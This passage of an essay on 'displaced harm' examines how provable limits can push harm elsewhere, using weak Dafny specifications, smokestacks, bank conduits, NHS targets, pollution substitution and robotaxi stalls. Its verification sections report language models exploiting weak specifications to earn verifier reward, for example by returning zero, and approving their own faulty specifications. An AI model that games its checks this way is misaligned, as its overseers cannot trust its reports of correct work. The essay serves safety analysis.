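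In this model, scores rise only when pupils learn more of the basics, so the teacher displaces harm without any failure of measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after passing test answers to pupils, which is a Goodhart effect. They note that such manipulation can also justify weaker incentives, so a smaller bonus helps with both problems. Better exam security would stop the cheating without restoring the lost lessons in creative thinking.

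### Goodhart effects inside a valid proof

A limit that a system provably respects may still poorly express what the people who set it wanted, and an optimiser can exploit that mismatch while the proof remains valid.

A system can cause an extremal Goodhart effect by operating just inside a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who permits every state in which the proxy clears some value c. A safety limit works the same way, treating a state barely inside the limit like one far inside it. Suppose engineers limited the data centre's cooling to 3 MW because the local transformers had never overheated below that level, but in their records the centre approached 3 MW for only a few minutes on hot days. A controller that runs at 3 MW for weeks respects the limit, but the records are no longer evidence that the transformers are safe.

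A system can also satisfy a clause vacuously, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. For example, a controller can satisfy "if the backup generator runs, its filters must be on" by never running the generator, even during a power cut at a hospital.

Finally, a clause may apply but be too weak to capture the intent. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a postcondition states what must be true of a program's output. If the postcondition for a program meant to find the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns zero will pass.

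People wrote weak specifications long before language models did. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one for IronFleet, a verified distributed system. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the original program did so. Other researchers disabled the code that filtered out duplicate requests, and the damaged system still passed verification.

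### AI-written programs with valid proofs and weak specifications

Training a language model to satisfy a verifier rewards it for exploiting any weakness in the specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to complete Dafny programs and rewarded it mainly for passing verification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan examined the outputs for five of those tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the model returned zero. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. That program was correct, but writing it took none of the skill the training was meant to build.

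These specifications came from the dataset, so the model exploited mistakes it had not made. Tan kept only the 1,149 of 2,334 tasks whose specifications another model judged faithful and not too revealing. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247. Some of the drop probably came from other changes to the tasks and the output format. Five examples are also too few to estimate how often the first model exploited a weak specification.

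Silva and colleagues provide firmer evidence that weak specifications are common in such datasets. Their tool looks for a second program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different output for the same input. In one benchmark task, the program must compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that returns 0 also passes verification, because the postcondition again requires only a non-negative number.

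In the VeriEquivBench benchmark, a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among files with a single program, 70.2% of the supposedly strong specifications allowed more than one output for some input. In a second benchmark, labelled by people, the tool's results differed from 20 of 218 labels, and 19 of those specifications were weaker than labelled. Some tasks have several right answers, but allowing more than one output is a mistake when only one is correct, as with the ladder.

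In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models write specifications, without asking them to write programs. They gave the models 581 programming-contest problems, turned each specification into runnable code, and checked whether it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other five did so on 21.5% to 57.8%.

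Weak specifications are easy to miss, as the results for GPT-5.3-Codex show. It succeeded on 77% of the problems when the tests checked only that its specifications accepted what they should, but on 58% when the tests also checked that they rejected what they should. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems that had a single right answer and for which the model had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. When they asked the model to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

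Most of these errors look like honest mistakes. *Re:Form* (2025) classifies 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny specifications. Sixty specifications were weaker than the reference, 51 could not be verified, and only four were trivial. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of programs in the Lean proof language, similarly finds that specifications written by Claude mostly fail because they misstate the intended relation or omit part of it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification from an existing problem set for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers. The specification fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it.

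Training can still turn occasional mistakes into a habit. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a vacuous specification that passes verification can earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails. Its training method therefore gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that no input can meet. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the model a fixed specification. A program that passes only because the model altered the specification scores below a partial proof of the original. With this method, the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which the model produced a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Using a fixed specification stops the model from weakening it, but doesn't correct one that was already weak.

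The word "verified" can cover very different claims. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified Python programs by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The verifier had mostly proved that the programs would finish and would not crash. This was largely a consequence of the method, whose example prompt contained no postcondition. Most of the programs still worked, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the ordinary tests, but the proofs provided little evidence that their output was correct.

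Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter method, which requires every component to have a postcondition tied to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or the tests could account for some of the failures.

### When a weak specification is not displaced harm

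The test for displaced harm is whether the limit itself adds to the harm. If someone deleted the requirement that the number of rungs be non-negative, a program that returns zero would be just as wrong and would still pass verification. The requirement doesn't help, but it doesn't cause the error, so the displaced harm is zero.

Strengthening the specification doesn't rule out displaced harm. A Dafny specification may allow exactly one output for every input and still not limit running time or memory. If a model chooses a slow algorithm because it is easier to prove correct, users get the right answer but wait longer than they would have without the proof requirement.

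The requirement could also draw effort away from the program, much as a bonus for test scores draws effort away from creative thinking. In the reproduction by Vempaty and colleagues, programs with postconditions passed tests less often than those without, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points depending on the benchmark. Diverted effort could explain this gap, but so could a tendency to write postconditions for harder problems, and the comparison does not separate the two.

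Telling these problems apart requires comparing the tracked variable with what people wanted from it, and then measuring what happened to everything else. Rechecking the proof doesn't help, because the proof is correct in every case.

| | The proof | The tracked variable | The total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | Correct about the measure | Within its limit, but no longer a guide to the goal | May stay the same or rise while the measure improves |
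| Weak specification | Correct about the clause as written | Meets a clause that permits bad outcomes | Much the same as without the clause |
| Displaced harm | Correct | Really safe | Falls or rises, depending on whether the harm prevented exceeds the harm and cost added elsewhere |

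## What does regulation show about how much harm moves?

The plant on the river is imaginary, but governments have limited real quantities for decades, and researchers have measured some of the harm those limits displaced. The companies, banks and hospitals involved looked for cheap ways to stay within the limits and left records, though they were not machines and had not been proven safe.

Many of them practised regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays much the same. For example, a company might reclassify its employees as contractors to avoid paying for sick leave. Regulatory arbitrage is a manoeuvre and displaced harm is a result, so either can occur without the other. A company that moves its registered office to avoid a filing fee may harm nobody, and a factory can displace harm by installing exactly the equipment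 its regulator recommended.

### Tall smokestacks

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began setting maximum concentrations for sulphur dioxide and other air pollutants in the early 1970s. Regulators used local ground-level monitors to determine whether an area complied. They therefore tracked the concentration of pollution in the nearby air, not the amount leaving the chimneys.

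A coal power station could lower the local concentration of sulphur dioxide by emitting less of it or by releasing the same amount from a taller smokestack. Winds are generally faster higher up, so gas from a tall stack spreads out and travels further. *Air Quality* (2011), by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the country had only two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Dates in the same report imply that about 40 of the stacks still in use in 2010 went into service before 1970, so the starting figure may be too low. The report also cites an estimate that equipping a typical plant to control its main air pollutants costs $107 million to $165 million, so a company could save a great deal by not cutting its emissions.

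The tall stacks carried pollution downwind without reducing total emissions, and gave it more time in the air to turn into ozone and fine particles. Modellers and atmospheric scientists interviewed by GAO had difficulty isolating how much stack height contributed to pollution crossing state lines. Weather also matters, and a hot, fast plume from a short stack can rise higher than the plume from a tall one. The figures measure how widely power companies used the substitute, but not how much harm it displaced.

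Congress began to repair the rule in 1977. It stopped states from giving power stations credit for excess stack height when setting their emission limits, though companies could still build tall stacks. If good engineering practice called for a stack of 600 feet and the company built one of 800, the state had to ignore the extra 200 feet. EPA did not finalise the details until 1985, and companies kept building in the meantime. Of the stacks still operating in 2010, 97 entered service from 1978 to 1984, compared with 59 from 1970 to 1977 and 12 from 1986 to 1989. Companies had presumably planned some of the 97 before the law changed.

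The height rule still did not limit total sulphur dioxide. Congress added a cap in 1990, with a trading programme meant to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. EPA then wrote rules for pollution that crosses state lines. A court found significant flaws in one of these in 2008, and EPA issued a new rule in 2011. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2011) reviewed the new rule for Congress.

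The old stacks remained in use after most of these repairs. In 2010, 56% of the boilers attached to tall stacks still had no scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide, and about 85% of the boilers without one dated from before 1980. But height alone is not evidence of evasion. GAO identified 17 stacks built since 1988 that were taller than the rule gives credit for, and every boiler attached to them had a scrubber.

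### Bank conduits

Capital requirements make a bank fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses before anyone else has to bear them. The tracked variable is the ratio of this capital to the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank can raise the ratio by finding more capital or taking fewer risks, but before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 it could also move assets into a conduit. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe how this worked:

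1. The bank set up a separate company, the conduit, which bought loans and mortgage securities that typically had three to five years to run.
2. The conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. This debt usually fell due within 30 days, so the conduit had to keep selling more of it to repay the old.
3. The bank promised to repay the investors if the conduit could not.

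If a bank had openly promised to cover losses on the assets, it would have needed as much capital as if it owned them. Banks therefore wrote "liquidity guarantees", which lapsed if the assets defaulted, but they defined default so that the investors' debt would almost always fall due before the guarantee lapsed. American regulators at first required no capital for these guarantees, and from 2004 required a tenth of the usual amount. A bank that had to hold $8 million against a set of loans could then move them into a conduit and hold $0.8 million, while still bearing nearly all of the risk.

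Conduit debt grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Citigroup sponsored $93 billion, slightly more than its regulatory capital. There is strong evidence that banks sponsored conduits to save capital. Banks with less capital relative to their assets issued more conduit debt with liquidity guarantees, but Acharya and colleagues found no such relationship for conduit debt whose guarantees brought no capital relief. Regulators in Spain and Portugal did not allow capital relief for liquidity guarantees, and banks there sponsored no conduits.

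In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began to refuse new conduit debt. Outstanding conduit debt fell to $833 billion by December. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back, and only 2.5% of all conduit debt defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks took the losses instead, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

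Only part of this counts as displaced harm. The regulatory ratio held steady while the actual capital behind the loans shrank, which is mainly a Goodhart effect, like moving the plant's outlet past the thermometer. Without a capital requirement, banks might have held the same loans with just as little capital. The rule probably did make runs more likely, because it rewarded banks for funding long-term loans with debt that investors could stop renewing within a month, though nobody has a separate figure for that added risk.

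Regulators undermined one fix before the crisis. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in vehicles similar to conduits. The board that sets American accounting standards then told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Its chairman reasoned that if a bank had the risk and reward, the operation "ought to be on your books". But in July 2004 four American banking regulators permanently allowed banks to leave those assets out when calculating their capital requirements. Regulators withdrew that exemption in 2010, after the losses.

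### Ambulances outside the emergency department

In the early 2000s the British government published "star ratings" for the trusts that run hospitals in England. To score well, a hospital had to get a growing share of patients through its emergency department within four hours. Managers of badly rated hospitals faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. The tracked variable was the time a patient spent in the department.

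Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The clock had not started for these patients, so hospitals could meet the target without treating them faster. The practice also harmed other people who needed those ambulances, and Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case. Doctors also reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

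The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people came. At least some of the improvement was real, because the share of surveyed patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so the hospitals' records considerably overstated how well they were doing.

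Nobody systematically counted the patients kept waiting in ambulances, and Bevan and Hood say they don't know how far gaming offset the gains. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE profile of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The two views are compatible, because a target can shorten most waits and still leave some patients waiting in ambulances.

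A target for eye patients is a clearer example of displaced harm. One major hospital met its limit on waits for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. New patients did see doctors sooner, but according to the hospital's own incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

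The NHS later limited uncounted waits at the hospital door by starting the four-hour clock at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever comes first. It also redesigned the separate targets for how quickly ambulances reach patients. Its medical director expected this to end "the culture of hitting the target but missing the point". Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* questioned this, because a crew could still meet the new targets by turning up and doing little.

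### Does cleaner air mean dirtier water?

To work out how much of a harm has moved, researchers need measurements of both the tracked variable and the untracked one. Large American factories provide both for pollution, because they must report each year how much of each of several hundred chemicals they release into air, water and land.

We have good physical reason to expect some harm to move. A wet scrubber removes the need for a tall smokestack, but it sprays water and chemicals through the exhaust gas. This leaves liquid waste, which can end up in a river. One power station in Pennsylvania installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and then emptied the waste into the Monongahela River.

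Studies disagree about how often air pollution rules shift pollution into water or land. Most rely on a feature of the Clean Air Act. If a single monitor in a county records a pollutant above its limit, EPA can declare the whole county in "non-attainment", and the state must then tighten its rules for polluters there. In a 2003 paper on the iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997, Greenstone compared plants in such counties with plants elsewhere and found no evidence that they released more into water or land. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, looked at many industries and found that regulated plants increased their water pollution by 105%.

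Much of the disagreement seems to come from which plants studies count as regulated. In a 2016 working-paper version, Gibson shows that states concentrate on plants close to the monitor that recorded pollution above the limit. Air pollution fell by 38% at plants within about a kilometre, but did not detectably fall at plants further away. Comparing whole counties therefore mixes a few plants that had to change with many that did not. When Gibson used whole counties, the effect on water pollution was also indistinguishable from zero.

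Greenstone also looked at year-to-year changes in emissions. When a plant installs a filter, its emissions drop sharply once and then stay level, so averaging the yearly changes makes the filter look almost useless. Gibson instead compared emission levels before and after regulation.

I would still not treat the 105% as precise. Few plants were close enough to a monitor to be included, and companies usually estimate their emissions from engineering models instead of measuring them. The increase in water pollution is also not statistically significant at some other choices of distance. In primary metals, the sector that includes iron and steel, water pollution rose by 219% while air pollution fell by only 4%, so it is hard to explain the changes as water pollution replacing air pollution.

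Other evidence mostly points the same way as Gibson's:

- EPA reports that releases from iron and steel plants rose steadily between 1993 and 2001, after adjusting for output, because new air pollution controls left more residue to dispose of. This is the industry in which Greenstone found no shift.
- Bi (2017), in *Cleansing the air at the expense of waterways?*, studied 228 American coal power stations and found that tougher air rules significantly increased toxic releases into both water and land.
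- Xiang, Fan and Yu (2026), in *From air to water*, studied a Chinese policy of 2001 that tightened air rules in selected cities. Sulphur dioxide from regulated firms fell by 15.9%, and their chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, rose by 11.0%.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because air emissions in Gibson's data are about six times as large as water emissions by weight. If a plant releases 600 kg into the air and 100 kg into water, Gibson's estimates imply 228 kg less in the air and 105 kg more in the water. By weight, a little under half of the reduction would have moved into the water. This is a rough calculation, and a kilogram in a river may do more or less damage than a kilogram in the air.

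Pollution can also move to another place. When a company had a regulated plant, air pollution from its unregulated plants in other counties rose by 13% according to the working paper and 11% according to the published version. For an average company, with 1.4 regulated plants and 21 others that could take on their production, the working paper estimates that the regulated plants cut their emissions by 4,772 pounds and the others added 2,740, which cancels 57% of the reduction. With the published 11% and everything else unchanged, the figure would be about 49%. The share of *harm* that moved is probably lower, since the other counties have cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people.

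The Chinese study also helps explain when displacement happens. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the shift to water-intensive equipment, such as wet scrubbers, that cleans exhaust gas at the end of the production process. Firms could also comply with the air rules by changing the process itself, and those that did reduced sulphur dioxide without adding to water pollution.

Regulators have responded by tracking more variables. In 1998 EPA issued its first rule to cover air and water pollution together, which applied to pulp and paper mills (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015, *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*). No rule specifically targeted the liquid waste from power stations' air pollution controls until 2015, 38 years after Congress encouraged the stations to install such controls instead of building tall stacks.

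### Crime often stays where it is

Police forces face a similar problem when they concentrate on "hot spots", the few streets or corners where most crime happens, because offenders could move to nearby streets. Researchers check for this by measuring crime in both the hot spot and the surrounding area, and they usually find that crime has not moved.

The Campbell Collaboration's review *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 27 of the studies were randomised trials. Crime fell by a small but meaningful amount in the hot spots, and nearby areas were more likely to see crime fall than rise. Criminologists call a fall in nearby crime a diffusion of benefits, and it means the displaced harm is negative. An earlier review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*,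 covers 44 studies and also describes crime displacement as rarely total.

Crime might move further than the next street. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep, Weisburd and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered areas larger than hot spots and found that displacement was not common there either. This evidence is somewhat weaker because none of the studies was a randomised trial.

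Harm moves only if shifting it is easier than reducing it, and for many offenders it may not be. A drug dealer's customers know one corner, and a thief may depend on one badly lit car park. Offenders who are unsure where the patrols end may also stay away from the whole neighbourhood. A power company, by contrast, has engineers who can find alternatives to buying a scrubber, and those alternatives work reliably.

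Counting crimes in nearby streets also tests for only one kind of displacement. Crime counts do not include the harm to residents whom the police stop and search without good reason.

Displacement seems to be partial more often than complete. The highest estimates here are around half, and for hot spots the best guess is below zero. But researchers can only measure displacement where data exist, and people tend to collect data on harms they already suspect, so a harm that nobody had thought of would be missing from all of these studies.

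### Are firms a good guide to verified systems?

Power companies built tall stacks because they cost the least, which is much the same reason the data centre's controller chose evaporation. That part of the analogy holds without assuming bad intentions. But firms differ from verified systems in ways that could make displacement either more or less common.

A regulated firm can break the rule or falsify its records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If the world model is accurate, a proof rules out both kinds of cheating on the tracked variable. The system must then either reduce the harm or shift it to a quantity the specification does not track, so some of the pressure that leads firms to cheat would instead lead the system to shift harm.

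People in a firm may also know that they are defeating a rule's purpose. The bankers did, since a rating agency's guide to conduits listed the capital savings as a benefit. Such knowledge restrains some people. Bevan and Hood call the most scrupulous health care providers "saints", who report their own failures even when doing so harms them. One London hospital, for example, suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. Other providers are "reactive gamers", who broadly share the government's goals but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity.

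A simple controller has no representation of what its limit is for, so it will not report that the water table is falling unless someone has designed it to. A more advanced AI system may fully understand the purpose, but the example of the reactive gamers suggests that understanding a purpose, and even sharing it, is not enough if the rewards depend on the measured quantity.

Regulators and courts can interpret a rule by its intent. The 1977 law did this when it required states to ignore any stack height beyond good engineering practice, regardless of monitor readings. A verifier can't do this because it checks only the clause as written.

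I think people overstate this difference, because regulators often don't use the power they have. The agencies that exempted conduits in 2004 already knew about Enron. EPA has described the side effects of established air pollution controls as "normal and assumed to be reasonable". The people responsible for a formal specification can also rewrite it, as Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act, but they first need a way to notice the harm, which the verifier does not provide.

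The speed at which harm moves may matter more than the amount. Tall smokestacks took about 15 years to spread, and conduit debt took three and a half years to double. Downwind states had time to complain and accountants had time to object, although they did not always succeed. A data centre's controller can switch from chillers to groundwater within an hour, and a thousand data centres running the same software can all make that switch on the same hot afternoon.

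A machine may search far more combinations of actions than an engineering department would, including ones no person would think to forbid. But a controller that operates only two valves has fewer ways to displace harm than a power company, which can hire lawyers, buy land and build a thousand-foot chimney. An AI agent with a budget and the authority to sign contracts would have most of the company's options and could explore them much faster.

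## Has it happened in machines with formal safety rules?

Formal rules for driving push harm onto other road users, although researchers have measured this mainly in simulation. The best records from real streets are of robotaxis, which follow cautious rules but have no formal proof of safety. Verified software also has faults and drawbacks that its proofs don't cover, but most of the known faults would exist without the proof too, so they are omissions rather than displaced harm.

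### A proof that the car is not to blame

The best-known formal safety rule for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because test driving alone can't show that the risk is low enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car has only one per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

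RSS formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting others from behind becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may suddenly brake at up to b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might even be accelerating at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The minimum safe distance is

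d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the rear car needs about 65.4 metres to stop (10 + 0.25 + 55.1). The front car needs 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

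If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. A collision can't happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the required braking to prevent a collision, so the cars reach either a safe gap or a standstill. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS, which covers movement along a lane, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

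The full theorem is that a car following the rules will not *cause* an accident, so the tracked variable is closer to blame than to injury. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that nobody could guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car boxed in by motorway traffic can't stop its neighbours from driving into it, and it can only avoid being boxed in by staying off the road.

The need for a manageable proof also influenced the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. They reject this because it could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front, and resolving the conflict would mean analysing all the vehicles together instead of in pairs. The simpler rules allow a pairwise proof, but they do less for a car about to be hit from behind.

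### What the safe distance costs other drivers

A longer following distance leaves room for fewer cars. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the 40.4-metre gap from the example, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour. Suppose an engineer wants the proof to hold however hard the front car brakes, and so treats b_max as infinite. The last term of the formula disappears, the gap grows to 65.4 metres, and the lane carries about 1,020 cars an hour, a loss of more than a third of its capacity.

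Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew about this problem. They wrote that an infinite b_max would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and proposed that regulators set reasonable values. They also wanted RSS to produce "useful" driving, meaning driving that doesn't block others. But usefulness is a design aim, and the theorem doesn't limit how long anyone is delayed.

Several studies have found the original rule too conservative. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2022), Hassanin, Wang and colleagues took 6,146 episodes of one car following another from recordings of drivers in Shanghai, including 223 near crashes. They ran two automated controllers through these episodes, with the original RSS distance and with a less conservative one. They mainly changed the rule by assuming that the car keeps its latest acceleration during the response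 time, instead of accelerating as hard as it can. For a car at a steady speed in the example above, this reduces the distance from 40.4 to 35 metres, plus a small gap they added for stationary cars.

The less conservative version gave higher average speeds, smoother acceleration and smaller gaps. RSS also made at least 80% of the human drivers' near crashes less severe. With one controller and the modified rule, the average minimum time to collision in most of those near crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

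This is fairly good evidence of displaced harm, since relaxing the limit reduced the harm. It isn't a clean test, because Hassanin and colleagues also had to adjust the controllers to keep them stable under the new rule. They also didn't compare RSS with having no limit, so the results measure only the harm from the last few metres of safety distance, not from the whole rule.

A very cautious car may also wait a long time for a gap when changing lanes. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) lets cars negotiate who goes first, and reports that noticeably more lane changes succeeded than under RSS. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) applies a similar idea to junctions without traffic lights and reports a balance between safety and efficiency in simulation. Negotiation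 gives the cars more information and more options, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the RSS limit, but they suggest that much of the delay is avoidable without giving up the safety rule.

Other drivers may also bear some of the crash risk. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, studied what happens when human drivers near an automated car ignore the rules. The automated car can then have to either hit the car in front or brake so hard that the car behind hits it. Under RSS, the rear driver is at fault in the second case, although someone may be hurt either way. If a crash was inevitable, braking hard changes who is hit but does not necessarily add to the harm.

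Qi's remedy is for automated cars to leave an extra gap and prepare to brake more gently. If half the cars on the road did this, the risk from human error would fall by 80%, according to an analysis of real driving data. The road would also carry fewer cars, with the reduction depending on traffic speed. Protecting the driver behind would therefore make everyone else's journey somewhat longer, although a large fall in crash risk may well be worth the delay.

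### When stopping is the safe option

When a driverless car can't continue, it usually comes to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping reduces the chance that the car will hit something. RSS similarly forbids a stationary car from starting while the gap ahead is unsafe, and a car that stays still can't hit anyone from behind.

Some advocates of provable safety have treated the harm from such stops as separate from safety. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay that argues for building a guarantee on RSS, considers attackers who make a car pull over unnecessarily or become a nuisance to other drivers. It concludes that these acts, "while unfortunate, are not safety issues". That is reasonable if the car stops at the kerb of a quiet road, but less so if it stops in front of an ambulance.

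On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Hundreds of robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were on the streets. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

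A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, few wait long, but if they send 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last must wait another 15 minutes. A check that delays one car by a few seconds on an ordinary day can therefore block a street when every car needs it at once.

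The fullest official account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Between noon and 11pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times, an average of nearly two stops per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary appears to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

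City records link robotaxis to three disrupted emergency responses:

- Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car fully blocked a street near a working fire and held up a fire crew, although the first crew had already arrived.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it probably on hold. Stopped robotaxis also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. In all, SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

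The delay to other road users passes the test for displaced harm, at least in part. Without the confirmation checks, the same cars would have treated the dark lights as four-way stops and moved on, perhaps with a slightly higher risk of a crash. Waymo itself attributes the backlog to the checks, and its main fix was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

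It is uncertain how much of the delay the Waymo cars caused. Losing the traffic lights would have caused long delays anyway, and SFMTA says it is hard to separate the two causes. The agency also thinks its staff recorded far fewer incidents than occurred, because they were busy with the emergency, and it has no access to Waymo's data on how long each stop lasted. The filing also does not explain why the car that blocked the ambulance had stopped. It may have been waiting for confirmation or stuck behind other cars.

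A rule for each car can also fail to cover what a fleet does, because every car in a jam could meet its own specification while together they close the road. Images from the outage show some robotaxis blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

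What happened during the outage is the closest parallel on a public street to the data centre's groundwater, but it did not involve a formally verified system. Waymo bases its safety case on simulation, road testing and crash records, and has published no proof that its cars satisfy a complete safety specification. The outage still shows that a cautious rule can move harm elsewhere, and the same thing could happen with a system that had been proven safe.

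### Later incidents, and which of them count

Waymo's cars blocked traffic again after the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in heavy traffic and that some ran out of power and needed towing, but nobody was hurt. Those that lost power probably went out with too little charge for the length of the jam, which is a planning failure rather than a safety stop.

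The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for stronger rules. In a letter described by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had not worked properly that night. This matters because any fallback that relies on stopping the car assumes that somebody can then move it.

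The fire department has 31 internal reports about self-driving cars, collected over several years. In *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), a department spokesman said that fire engines had ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping keeps the car from hitting the engine but blocks the engine's way. This is probably displaced harm, though a car without the instruction to stop might also have driven into the engine's path. A better rule would require the car to clear the way, as human drivers must.

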